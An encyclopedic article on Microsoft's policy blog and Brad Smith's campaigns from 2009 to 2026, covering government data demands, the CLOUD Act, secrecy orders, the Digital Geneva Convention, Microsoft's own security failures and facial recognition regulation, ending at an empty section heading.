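# Microsoft On the Issues: the company's policy blog under Brad Smith, 2009 to 2026

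## The 2009 launch and the dispute over government access to customer data

Microsoft states its positions on law and public policy on its blog, Microsoft On the Issues. Brad Smith, then the company's general counsel, opened it on 9 January 2009 and still writes for it as vice chair and president. The blog's longest-running dispute began in 2013 and is about when governments may read data that customers store on Microsoft's servers. Smith later used the blog to propose a treaty on cyberattacks and laws on facial recognition, and most of his recent posts are about AI.

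Smith had done legal work for Microsoft for a decade and a half when the blog launched. According to *Brad Smith*, a profile from the UN's weather agency, WMO, he joined the company in 1993 from the law firm Covington & Burling, initially leading its legal team in Europe. He became general counsel in 2002 and spent the next decade resolving Microsoft's antitrust disputes with governments. He became president in 2015 and also vice chair in 2021.

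### The launch and the early blog

In *Welcome to Microsoft On The Issues*, Smith wrote that Microsoft was starting the blog because technology had a growing place in public debate. The company already argued in public about broadband, privacy, patents, competition law, trade and immigration, and it wanted a quicker and more direct way to do so. Smith promised a "transparent dialogue" with readers and invited comments. The first subject was job training, an area in which Microsoft ran its own programs. Pamela Passman, who ran Microsoft's global corporate affairs, wrote about workforce skills because the United States was in recession and the new Congress was working on a stimulus package. Smith's post added that training should be a major part of the package.

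PRWeek, a trade magazine for public relations, interviewed Smith about the launch, and a blogger later reposted its article as *Microsoft launches a policy blog* (2012). Smith told the magazine that Microsoft had to adapt to "the changing nature of dialogue on public issues" and that he saw little real interaction on other companies' policy sites. He wanted an informal style and expected 30 to 50 employees to write eventually, mostly legal and government-affairs staff or business leaders. He hoped to reach officials, journalists, academics, think tanks and the public-affairs staff of other technology companies, a narrow audience for a blog presented as a conversation. ACT, a technology trade group, welcomed the blog on its first day and mentioned that Verizon, Cisco and Google already had policy blogs.

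By 2013 the blog had an editor, Jeff Meisner. Microsoft's archive lists 29 posts from January to April of that year, written by fourteen Microsoft employees and one guest, the Stanford economist Susan Athey. Only three carry Smith's by-line. Patents, schools, computer-science teaching and immigration come up often. In the first eight days of January, deputy general counsel Dave Heiner wrote three posts about US regulators' handling of Google, a competitor, including one titled "The FTC and Google: A Missed Opportunity". Microsoft's list of posts tagged with Smith's name for 2009 and 2010 includes two on replacing a highway bridge near the company's headquarters, as well as others on immigration, a search deal with Yahoo and confidence in cloud computing.

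The Official Microsoft Blog is a separate publication for general company announcements, but Microsoft did not strictly divide posts between it and On the Issues. Some of the best-known posts in the dispute over customer data appeared on the Official Microsoft Blog first, or on both blogs. In the winter of 2013 to 2014, Microsoft published Smith's posts on surveillance on the Official Microsoft Blog, alongside weekend roundups about Windows Phone and the video game *Titanfall*.

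### After the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Some described how the agency obtained data from American technology companies, including Microsoft. Microsoft could not respond fully because the government barred it from publishing even the number of national security orders it received. On 19 June the company asked a court for permission to publish that number.

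The government lawyers had still not responded by 16 July, when Smith wrote to Attorney General Eric Holder, asking him to step in personally and complaining that "the Constitution itself is suffering" (Microsoft, 2013). In the public version, *Responding to government legal demands for customer data*, posted on the blog the same day, Microsoft denied that any government had direct access to customers' email or held the company's encryption keys. It said that when a valid order named a particular account, staff pulled the content from servers, where it was unencrypted, and handed it over. The company also said that it had complied with four criminal requests for business customers' data in all of 2012 and had never given up such data for national security purposes.

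Talks with the Justice Department continued through the summer. On 30 August, Microsoft's blog post *Standing together for greater transparency* (2013) reported that the talks had failed after six extensions of the government's deadline, and that Microsoft and Google would both continue their lawsuits. The government had by then offered to publish its own yearly totals, but Smith wanted more detail, above all a count of orders for the content of messages separate from orders for subscriber information.

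The December posts went further, because the press had since reported that governments were intercepting data in transit between companies' data centers without a legal order. *Protecting customer data from government snooping* (Smith, 2013), published on the Official Microsoft Blog on 4 December, classed such snooping with malware as an "advanced persistent threat", a term security engineers use for determined and well-funded attackers. Microsoft promised to encrypt customer content on its way to the company and between data centers by the end of 2014, and to open centers where governments could inspect source code for hidden means of access. It would also challenge in court any secrecy order that barred it from telling a business or government customer that a government had demanded the customer's data. It would object on jurisdictional grounds when a government sought such customers' content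 stored in another country.

Four days later Smith joined Apple, Google, Facebook and other companies in asking governments to limit surveillance to specific suspects under judicial review. His post about the request appeared first on Microsoft On the Issues and then on the Official Microsoft Blog. In it he summarized the commercial problem: "People won't use technology they don't trust." Engadget's *Microsoft's immediate plans against NSA 'threat'* (2013) likewise interpreted the measures of 4 December as reassurance, particularly for foreign governments and businesses outside the United States.

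The Justice Department settled in early 2014, giving Microsoft part of what it had asked for. The company could then publish the number of national security orders it received in each six-month period, but only as a range. In a second case that year, Microsoft challenged a secrecy order attached to a National Security Letter, a demand the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, and the government withdrew the letter.

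Neither encryption nor published totals protected customer data from court orders, which were the serious worry for a company selling cloud storage in Europe. Encrypting a cable protects the data from someone tapping it, but a court can still order Microsoft to hand over data that the company is able to retrieve.

### The emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 Microsoft went to court against a US search warrant for the emails of a customer who was not a US citizen and whose account was kept in a Microsoft data center in Dublin. The government argued that a US company had to hand over data it controlled, wherever that data was stored. Microsoft replied that US warrants do not apply abroad and that the United States already had an agreement with Ireland for obtaining such evidence under Irish law. *Our work to protect customers and help the law keep up*, published by Microsoft, adds that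 if the US government could take data from Dublin on its own authority, other governments could claim the same right to Americans' data.

A federal court in New York ruled for the government in July 2014, and Microsoft (2014) published Smith's response the same day. Two years later, a three-judge appeals panel ruled that the warrant was unlawful. The Justice Department took the case to the Supreme Court, where 289 groups and individuals from 37 countries filed briefs supporting Microsoft.

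During the case, Smith also lobbied for a new statute. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2017, and Microsoft used blog posts that summer and autumn to urge Congress to replace the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the law under which the warrant was issued. TechCentral (2018) reported that in February 2018 Microsoft joined Apple, Google, Facebook and Oath in letters supporting the bills that became the CLOUD Act, the US law on when authorities may obtain data that a US company stores abroad. The Supreme Court heard the Irish case on 27 February. Congress then passed the act as part of a large spending bill, which the president signed on 23 March, and the case became moot.

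The act favored the government on the question Microsoft had litigated for four years, and US warrants now reach data held overseas. Smith nevertheless called it "a good compromise" in *Statement by Microsoft President Brad Smith*. WinBuzzer, a technology news site, was less impressed, pointing out that Microsoft had fought for a different resolution. It suggested that Smith had reason to welcome this one because the justices had seemed unpersuaded at the hearing.

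Smith made a fuller case for the CLOUD Act on the blog on 3 April. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act is an important step forward* (2018) separates what the law preserves from what it creates. The law preserves comity, the practice by which a court weighs another country's law before ordering someone to break it. At the Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan had asked the government's lawyer whether a court should do this when US and foreign law conflict, and the lawyer had said yes. The act expressly leaves this common-law practice unchanged. So if a warrant for a European customer's email conflicted with the EU's new data protection regulation, which was to take effect the next month, Microsoft could still ask an American judge to weigh the European rule.

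The CLOUD Act mainly creates a system of agreements between governments. Under the older treaties, a foreign police force that wants emails from a US company sends its request through the US government, which can take a long time. Under a CLOUD Act agreement, police in each country can seek data from companies in the other far more directly. The agreement also allows a provider to tell the foreign government that a US warrant affects one of its citizens, and the provider has a statutory right to challenge a warrant that exceeds the agreement and conflicts with foreign law.

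Civil-liberties groups objected to this system. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's data jurisdiction problems may have been resolved by new Trump law* quotes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) rejecting the idea that the United States could declare a country safe on human rights and then stop checking its individual requests. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had similar worries. WinBuzzer reported a further objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that a foreign government could collect an American's messages under an agreement and pass them to US police without the police ever needing a warrant. The foundation also complained that Congress had held no hearing and no separate floor vote on the act.

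Microsoft replied in the April post that its support had depended on safeguards. Only countries that respect the rule of law, privacy, free expression and fair trials, and that prohibit torture and arbitrary detention, can qualify for an agreement. The executive branch must explain how each country meets the test, and Congress then has 180 days to reject the agreement. Microsoft also argued that the agreements would push governments toward narrow requests under judicial review or oversight, and could not require companies to be able to decrypt data.

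This answers the ACLU's objections only in part. Most of these safeguards apply once, when a country is approved, but the ACLU objected that no American official would review a bad request sent after approval. Smith's best answer is the requirement of judicial review or oversight, but its value depends on the requesting country's courts. He did not address the warrant problem.

Microsoft's customers abroad ended up with less protection than the company had argued for. Storing data in Dublin no longer puts it beyond the reach of a US warrant. A European customer instead depends on Microsoft to notice a conflict of laws, decide to go to court over it, and persuade an American judge. Smith knew how much this depended on trust, and the post ends by noting that the company had sued the US government four times.

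### Secrecy orders

The fourth of those lawsuits was about whether customers would find out that the government had demanded their data. When police searched an office filing cabinet, the owner generally knew and could call a lawyer, but when they serve a warrant on a cloud provider, the customer learns of it only if the provider is allowed to tell them. Microsoft's *Keeping secrecy the exception, not the rule* (2016) announced the suit on 14 April and reported that the government had required secrecy for 2,576 legal demands in the previous 18 months. In 1,752 of them, or 68 percent, the secrecy order had no end date.

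Microsoft asked a federal court in Washington State to find such orders unconstitutional. It argued that the First Amendment protects its right to talk to its customers and that the Fourth gives people a right to know when the government searches their property. Smith accepted that some investigations need secrecy, such as when a suspect might destroy evidence or hurt someone. He wanted the Justice Department, or failing that Congress, to require prosecutors to show a need for each order and to allow renewals only while that need lasted.

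The Intercept's *Microsoft Says U.S. Is Abusing Secret Warrants* (2016) contrasted the suit, which Microsoft had started, with Apple's fight that spring over a locked iPhone, which the FBI had started. Scott Bekker (2016), a columnist who covers Microsoft, found the business motive mostly unstated in the complaint. He did pick out one sentence, in which Microsoft's lawyers wrote that rising demands and rising secrecy had "combined to undermine confidence in the privacy of the cloud". Smith was more open about the motive in his post, writing that business customers regularly told Microsoft they wanted to know about government demands and to have their own lawyers decide whether to fight them.

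A judge let the First Amendment challenge go forward. In October 2017, before the court ruled on whether the secrecy orders were constitutional, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to justify such orders more carefully and to stop seeking indefinite ones. Microsoft dropped the case and called the new policy "an unequivocal win for our customers".

In June 2021 the press reported that the Justice Department under President Trump had secretly sought the records of journalists, members of Congress and their staff. Smith wrote an opinion piece for the Washington Post, which the blog linked to, and told reporters that the orders were hurting American technology companies in Europe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Smith Says Secret Subpoenas Hurt U.S. Tech Companies* (2021). On 30 June the blog published testimony to the House Judiciary Committee by Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice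 president whose team handles government demands. In *The need for legislative reform on secrecy orders*, Burt said that federal agencies had served Microsoft with 2,400 to 3,500 secrecy orders each year since 2016, a quarter to a third of all the legal demands it received from them. The figures in the 2016 lawsuit come to about 1,700 a year. The two counts may not cover the same orders, but there is no sign in them that the 2017 policy reduced the number, and Burt said that Microsoft was still receiving orders with no end date.

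Burt also gave examples of cases in which secrecy orders had been used. In one, the account belonged to a victim of the crime, and in another the owner had agreed to the search. In a third, prosecutors were negotiating with an organization over documents while secretly demanding the same documents from Microsoft. One of the 2017 subpoenas was for the account of a congressional staff member. Microsoft did not know whose account it was, and learned the circumstances only after the secrecy order expired and it notified the person.

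He asked Congress for seven changes. The central ones were a limit of about 90 days on secrecy orders, which a judge could renew, and a written finding, based on specific facts, that secrecy was necessary and narrowly drawn. The government would have to notify the target once an order expired. When police wanted the email of a single employee or student, judges would have to ask whether someone at the company or university could safely be told. Providers would also gain a clear statutory right to challenge orders.

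Much of this is in the NDO Fairness Act (an NDO, or non-disclosure order, is another name for a secrecy order). The House passed it unanimously on 31 August 2026, according to *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026), from Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's office. It was the third time the House had passed the bill, according to *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), from Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition that includes Microsoft. The earlier versions never became law. This one went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 September.

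The House debate shows how little the 2017 policy had secured. The policy originally aimed to limit secrecy orders to one year, but in GovInfo's record of the debate, a supporter of the bill told the House that the limit was now three years and that the department could ignore it at will. Microsoft's *House passes historic reforms to rein in secret surveillance* thanked leaders of both parties and stated the company's interest more directly than the 2016 complaint had, saying that overuse of secrecy orders "discourages adoption of the cloud". Members of Congress had a more personal interest, because both of the investigations that the post describes, one under Trump and one under Biden, had involved secret demands for members' records.

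### The review of the Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 a dispute arose over surveillance by a government that was itself a Microsoft customer. On 6 August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September Smith announced in "Update on ongoing Microsoft review" that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

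Microsoft's privacy commitments of the previous twelve years also applied to the ministry. Reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records and did not open the ministry's content, so it was easier to confirm how much storage the ministry used than what it stored. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees, some of whom the company had fired over protests, called the decision a victory but considered it inadequate. Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military was unaffected, and the campaign continued to demand that the company end all of it.

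## The 2017 proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention

By early 2017 Smith had spent more than three years arguing about what data governments could legally order Microsoft to hand over. His next campaign was about hacking by governments. On 14 February 2017 he proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would bind governments not to attack civilians and companies online in peacetime. He made the proposal in a post on the blog and in a speech at the RSA Conference, a large computer-security meeting in San Francisco.

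### What Smith asked for

In his 2017 post *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention*, Smith called North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures a turning point. Earlier state hacking had mostly been military or economic espionage, but North Korea was punishing a private company for making a film. Disputes over stolen trade secrets followed in 2015, and election-related hacking in 2016. Smith also pointed out that private companies own most of what such attacks hit, from undersea cables to data centers, so their engineers respond before any government does. Microsoft had recently used court orders to take down 60 internet domains linked to state hacking.

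Smith wanted governments to make six commitments, which MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* listed:

1. Do not target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure.
2. Help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks.
3. Report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.
4. Show restraint in developing cyberweapons, and keep any that exist limited, precise and impossible to reuse.
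5. Work to stop cyberweapons from spreading.
6. Limit offensive operations so that they do not cause mass damage.

In the post he added a ban on hacking to steal intellectual property. The United States and China had agreed to such a ban in 2015, and Smith took their deal as evidence that governments could negotiate about hacking. He suggested that the United States and Russia try negotiating next.

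Microsoft would have benefited directly. The first commitment would have protected the company, and the third would have required intelligence agencies to tell it, free of charge, about the flaws they had found in its products. Customers who installed the fixes would have benefited too.

Smith also wanted an independent organization to investigate attacks and publish evidence showing which state was responsible. Technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would staff it. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He argued that only public exposure would convince governments that breaking the rules would have consequences.

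Under the proposal, technology companies would become a "neutral Digital Switzerland". They would protect customers everywhere, never help attack them, and send security fixes to all users, whoever the attacker was. In the speech, also titled *The Need for a Digital Geneva Convention*, Smith (2017) said companies should refuse to help with attacks "regardless of the government that may ask us to do so". That included the US government, which mattered because Microsoft was trying to reassure foreign customers after the surveillance disputes.

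### How far the Geneva analogy holds

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, and Smith wanted a treaty for peacetime. He openly based his case on this difference, arguing that civilians had treaty protection from an enemy army but that governments had made no comparable promise not to hack them in peacetime.

The analogy is weaker on what governments would have to give up. The 1949 convention applies only in wars and occupations, whereas a peacetime treaty would restrict the routine work of intelligence services. They regularly break into foreign networks, and much of the information they want is on private companies' machines.

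Smith's comparison between technology companies and the Red Cross has a similar weakness. Unlike the Red Cross, which does not sell equipment to the armies whose wounded it treats, Microsoft sells software to governments and their militaries, and attackers often get in through flaws in that software.

### The campaign on the blog in 2017

In April the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, issued a declaration on norms for how states behave online. Norms are rules of conduct that states or companies accept without being legally bound by them. In a post on 13 April, Smith (2017) welcomed the declaration but complained that voluntary norms "are just that: 'voluntary.'" Microsoft published three papers the same day. Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal* (2017) described them as setting out binding rules for states, rules for companies and a plan for the attribution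 body.

Microsoft's paper *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* expanded the rules for states to ten clauses. Governments would also promise not to put back doors in mass-market products, and not to hack the accounts of journalists or of citizens involved in elections. The systems that states must not attack include cloud services, a growing part of Microsoft's business. However, the company retreated on software flaws. In February it had asked governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. In the paper it asked for "a clear policy" on acquiring, keeping and using them, with a strong mandate to report, which would let agencies keep some.

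A month later, the WannaCry attack gave Smith his best example. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) explained that the attackers used a method stolen from the NSA to exploit a Windows flaw. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, but many computers still lacked it when the attack began on 12 May. The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, and Britain's National Health Service canceled more than 19,000 appointments.

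Smith blamed governments' stockpiles. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2017), he wrote that the equivalent with conventional weapons would be the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Google and Facebook declined to comment on the post.

Herb Lin, a cyber-policy scholar at Stanford, disagreed the next day. In *Microsoft's Response to WannaCrypt*, Lin (2017) argued that the risk of a leak is one drawback to weigh when an agency decides whether to report a flaw, and that the benefits of keeping the flaw secret may be greater in a given case. Administrators had also had two months to install the fix. Lin added that if the NSA had tipped Microsoft off before the March update, the agency had reported the flaw, though perhaps late.

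Lin's point about the fix is strong, though earlier reporting would have given customers more time to install it. The attack was also weak evidence for the treaty as a whole, because Smith attributed it to North Korea, which had little reason to sign such a treaty or obey it.

On 9 November Smith took the proposal to the United Nations in Geneva. Waterman (2017), in *Microsoft's Smith adds 'cyber Red Cross' to his 'digital Geneva Convention' call*, reported that Smith told the story of Henri Dunant, the Geneva businessman who saw the slaughter at Solferino in 1859 and persuaded governments to treat army medics as neutral. Smith wanted the same status for technology companies that respond to attacks. In a post the next day, Microsoft's *We need to modernize international agreements to create a safer digital world* (2017), he estimated that a treaty could take up to a decade of work and asked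 governments to make better use of existing law in the meantime.

A UN group of government experts had agreed on 11 norms in 2015, but its successor failed to build on them in 2017. *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), an article published by the World Economic Forum, called this a dead end and said the existing norms were so vague that states could keep violating them.

On 1 December the blog published *Norms are a valid and timely option for building global cybersecurity* (2017). Microsoft now said that norms, agreed region by region, "may be the best short-term way" to protect civilians, and suggested that Southeast Asian governments build on the 2015 list. In April Smith had objected that norms were voluntary. The company now argued that governments could agree on them more easily than on a treaty, which remained its long-term aim. This was partly a return to an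 older position, since Microsoft had proposed norms for states in 2015 and for its own industry in 2016, as CircleID (2017) pointed out.

### The Tech Accord and the Paris Call

Companies could make promises without waiting for governments. In April 2018, 34 of them launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, with four principles: stronger defense, no offense, help for others in building their defenses, and collective action. Microsoft counted more than 145 members by December 2020, and the Accord later reported 162.

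French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018. States, companies and civil society groups can support the call, which has nine principles. The Tashkent Times reported that 51 states joined at the start, including every EU member, but that China, Russia and the United States did not. The Council of Europe counted 130 companies and business groups among the early supporters, along with 90 academic bodies and nongovernmental organizations.

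The United States joined the Paris Call in November 2021, according to GigaLaw's *U.S. Joins 80 Countries in International Agreement on Cybersecurity* (2021). The Paris Peace Forum, where Macron launched the call, now counts about 1,200 supporters, including 80 states, more than 700 companies and 350 civil society organizations. Like the Tech Accord, it has no legal force.

### Objections and Microsoft's replies

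Mikko Hypponen, a security researcher at the Finnish company F-Secure, told MIT Technology Review that governments were at the start of an arms race and still expected to gain from it. He thought they would accept controls eventually, as they had with nuclear weapons, but not soon. Sheikh-Khalil wrote in *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, published on a law journal's website, that some states might stay out and build up their capabilities while others held back. Smith conceded much of this by allowing a decade for the convention, but that does not explain why a government that is good at hacking would ever sign.

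Verification is harder for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons. Sheikh-Khalil wrote that a state can easily conceal a hacking operation or its ties to the hackers, and would be unlikely to let inspectors into its computers. Smith's attribution body would not always need that access, because it would study particular attacks, and much of the evidence is on the victims' networks. But linking an attack to a government can depend on secret intelligence, which agencies would be reluctant to share with a panel that included foreign experts.

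Sheikh-Khalil also reported a worry that authoritarian governments would write loopholes into a treaty to legitimize censorship. Smith had said in April that governments should not use the framework to impose new limits on content. Microsoft could not have enforced this condition once governments began negotiating.

International law already applied to conduct online, as the 2015 expert group had confirmed, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. But Smith wrote in his November post that the charter does not define force, and that many lawyers take it to mean armed force causing injury, death or destruction. An attack can disable a hospital's computers without causing physical damage. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how existing law applies to cyberspace, reports that its experts could not agree on whether the charter covers such a loss of function.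 This was Smith's best legal argument because it identified a specific gap, though governments could also close that gap by agreeing on how to read the charter.

The proposal also raised the question of what standing a company had to propose a treaty. Sheikh-Khalil was unsure whether any company had done so before but did not think the proposal's origin should count against it. Smith's answer was that private citizens had led the founding of the Red Cross in 1863 and governments had followed. Political scientists call people or organizations that campaign for new rules of conduct "norm entrepreneurs", and some have studied Microsoft as one. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* also lists a proposal from Google and describes companies taking on work that governments used to do. The term "norm entrepreneur" does not settle whether a company should have that role. Microsoft knows a great deal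 about attacks, but it was also proposing rules that would protect it.

Sean Kanuck of the International Institute for Strategic Studies objected to the promise of neutrality. He argued that companies that refused to take part in any cyberattack would also be refusing to help stop a genocidal regime, as The Perspective's *We All Carry Weapons In Our Pockets* (2019) reports.

Microsoft argued in a paper that norms at least put violators on notice and can grow into something stronger, in reply to those who expected states to ignore any norm. The next big test of such norms came in December 2020.

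### SolarWinds and Microsoft's own security

In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had put malware into an update of network-management software from the Texas company SolarWinds. More than 17,000 customers may have installed the update, and the hackers then targeted some of them further, including US government agencies. US officials later blamed Russia. Smith's post of 17 December, Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020), argued that this was not "espionage as usual", because the hackers had endangered thousands of organizations to spy on a few. He called for binding rules against such attacks, better intelligence sharing and consequences for the states responsible.

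He also asked for a coalition of the world's democracies and leading technology companies. This was very different from a Digital Switzerland because Microsoft was now proposing to take sides in defense, though it could still refuse to take part in attacks.

Smith wrote that the hackers had compromised more than 40 Microsoft customers through "additional and sophisticated measures". He did not mention that one of their methods exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported in June 2024 that Microsoft engineer Andrew Harris had found the weakness years earlier in software that lets employees sign in once to use many programs. An intruder who had already broken into a customer's own server could steal a key from it, forge credentials and enter the customer's cloud accounts as a legitimate user.

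Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until it had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers and that the change could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon cloud contract. Outside researchers published the technique in 2017. Russian hackers later used it to take data from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. After the attack became public, Microsoft advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed.

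Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike, but former colleagues supported his account and Microsoft did not dispute it. The company said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Smith had told Congress in 2021 that the hackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. His statement depends on a narrow definition of vulnerability that excludes weaknesses an intruder can use only after breaking into a customer's server. When Smith criticized governments in 2017 for keeping quiet about flaws they knew of, Microsoft was, by Harris's account, doing much the same with one of its own flaws.

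A second case had already damaged the company's standing. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in 2021. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

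The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said it needed an overhaul. It also criticized the company's candor. Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft in September 2023 and admitted to the board in November that it was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

Smith testified to a House committee on 13 June 2024. In his written testimony, posted on the blog as *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report "without equivocation or hesitation" and apologized to those affected. Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work. A third of the individual-performance part of top executives' bonuses would depend on security, which would also count in every employee's review.

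Smith was less forthcoming about ProPublica's article, which had appeared that morning. He complained about the timing and said he had not yet read it, according to Miller (2024) in *TRANSCRIPT*. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that he again asked the government to create consequences for foreign state hackers. In his written testimony, he said that international law and norms were still incomplete and lacked "meaningful enforcement".

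The two positions are compatible, since both the state that breaks in and the company that makes it easy can be at fault. But the board's findings weakened Smith's case for giving companies a role on the internet like that of the Red Cross. A treaty might have discouraged the Chinese hackers, but Microsoft could have made the old key useless to them by retiring it on time.

### The treaty idea in 2025 and 2026

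Governments have not adopted a Digital Geneva Convention. A United Nations working group open to all member states ended in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum on state conduct online. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty, while the United States and its European allies have preferred norms and existing law. Smith originally wanted a treaty too, which put him closer to Russia than to the United States on the form of an agreement, though he and Russia had very different rules in mind.

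The Tech Accord still campaigns for restraint, including limits on the spread of commercial hacking tools. In its annual report for 2026, it found that international cybersecurity was still deteriorating and put the year's assessment, which it always expresses as a temperature, at 95 degrees Celsius (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2026).

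## The 2018 call to regulate facial recognition

AI became one of Smith's main policy subjects in 2018. On 17 January the Official Microsoft Blog announced *The Future Computed*, a book with a foreword by Smith and Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI research. In the book, Smith and Shum (2018) listed six principles for developing AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. They asked how society should govern AI but did not propose a law. Six months later Smith called on the US government to regulate facial recognition, AI software that identifies a person by comparing an image of a face with stored images. As with the treaty on cyberattacks, he wanted binding rules in a field where Microsoft did business.

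### The immigration contract and the July post

In January 2018 a Microsoft marketing post described a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and said the agency might use facial recognition. In mid-June, while the government was separating immigrant children from their families at the southern border, a tweet about the post spread quickly. Critics told Microsoft to cancel the contract. Some employees objected too, and Versano and Heath (2018) reported that these employees were concerned about immigration and border control in particular.

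Smith responded on the blog on 13 July with *Facial recognition technology*. He wrote that the ICE contract covered email, calendars, messaging and document management, and that ICE was not using it for facial recognition. He added that Microsoft had not worked on any project related to separating families. He did not offer to cancel the contract. Most of the post is about what governments and companies might do with facial recognition in future.

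A government could track everywhere a person had walked in the past month, or keep a database of everyone who attended a political rally. Shops in a mall could share records of what each visitor looked at and bought. The software also made more mistakes with women and people of color, so police might investigate or arrest the wrong person. Smith warned that fixing the bias would not be enough, because even an unbiased system makes errors and an accurate one can still threaten basic freedoms.

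Smith thought the government should set rules for technology companies because, unlike them, it is elected. Some critics wanted the companies to decide which government uses of facial recognition to allow. Smith argued that one company's refusal to sell would achieve little because agencies could buy from its competitors.

Smith's point about elections is weaker than it sounds. A company that declines to sell software to the police is choosing its customers, not regulating the government, and Smith wrote in the same post that Microsoft had already turned down some customers because of human rights risks. A law on facial recognition would also not have affected the ICE contract that people were protesting. His point about competitors is stronger, since a law would bind all of them.

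Smith wanted Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission, like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, to advise it on legislation. He suggested eight questions for governments to consider but did not yet answer them. They included whether to set minimum accuracy levels, whether shops should need consent, and what rights a misidentified person should have.

Microsoft promised to work on reducing bias, publish principles for facial recognition, tell customers more about the technology's limits, and take part in the policy debate. It also said it would be slower to take on facial recognition projects. Smith admitted that Microsoft could control its own facial recognition service more easily than it could control what customers built themselves on its cloud.

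Smith took a similar position on military sales in October, when Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) explained why the company was bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. He argued that Microsoft would have less say over the ethics of military AI if it withdrew from the market. Employees who objected could ask to move to other projects. The company promised to push for laws and policies on the responsible use of AI, but the post names no military use that Microsoft would refuse.

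### The December proposals

By December Smith was no longer asking for a study. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, published on the 6th, he urged governments to start passing laws in 2019. His main proposals were:

- Companies that sell facial recognition must explain in plain terms what it can and cannot do.
- They must let independent testers check it for accuracy and bias and publish the results.
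- Organizations that use it must have qualified people review the results before making decisions with serious consequences for someone.
- Businesses must post a clear notice where they use it to identify customers. Anyone who then enters the premises, or continues using an online service with such a notice, has consented.
- Police must have a court order to use it for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public, except in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury.

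Smith argued that without laws regulating facial recognition there would be a "commercial race to the bottom". A company that turned down a dangerous project would lose the business to a less careful competitor, so companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and succeeding in the market. A law would set a minimum standard for all companies. This is a good argument for having a law, but it does not show how strict the law should be, since a ban on sales to police would end the race for police contracts just as effectively as a minimum standard.

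The proposals would also have benefited Microsoft. In November the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had tested 127 facial recognition algorithms and ranked Microsoft's at or near the top for accuracy. Compulsory testing would have put more pressure on weaker competitors. Microsoft was also helping shops use the technology, and the proposals would have let them obtain customers' consent with little more than a sign at the door. Smith acknowledged that European law already required more.

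Microsoft adopted six principles for its own work on facial recognition and restated them on 17 December (Microsoft, 2018): fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Most are promises to try, or to encourage customers, but two are firmer. Microsoft would ban unlawful discrimination in its terms of service, and it would not deploy the technology where, in its own judgment, surveillance by law enforcement would put democratic freedoms at risk.

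The ACLU of Washington replied within a week in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018), which agreed with Smith about the dangers but objected that he treated widespread use as inevitable. It argued that a sign at the door offers no real choice to someone whose only local grocery store scans faces. It also objected that his limit on police covered tracking specified people but not general surveillance of everyone in a public place. The group wanted Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to support a federal moratorium on government use.

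### The Washington State law

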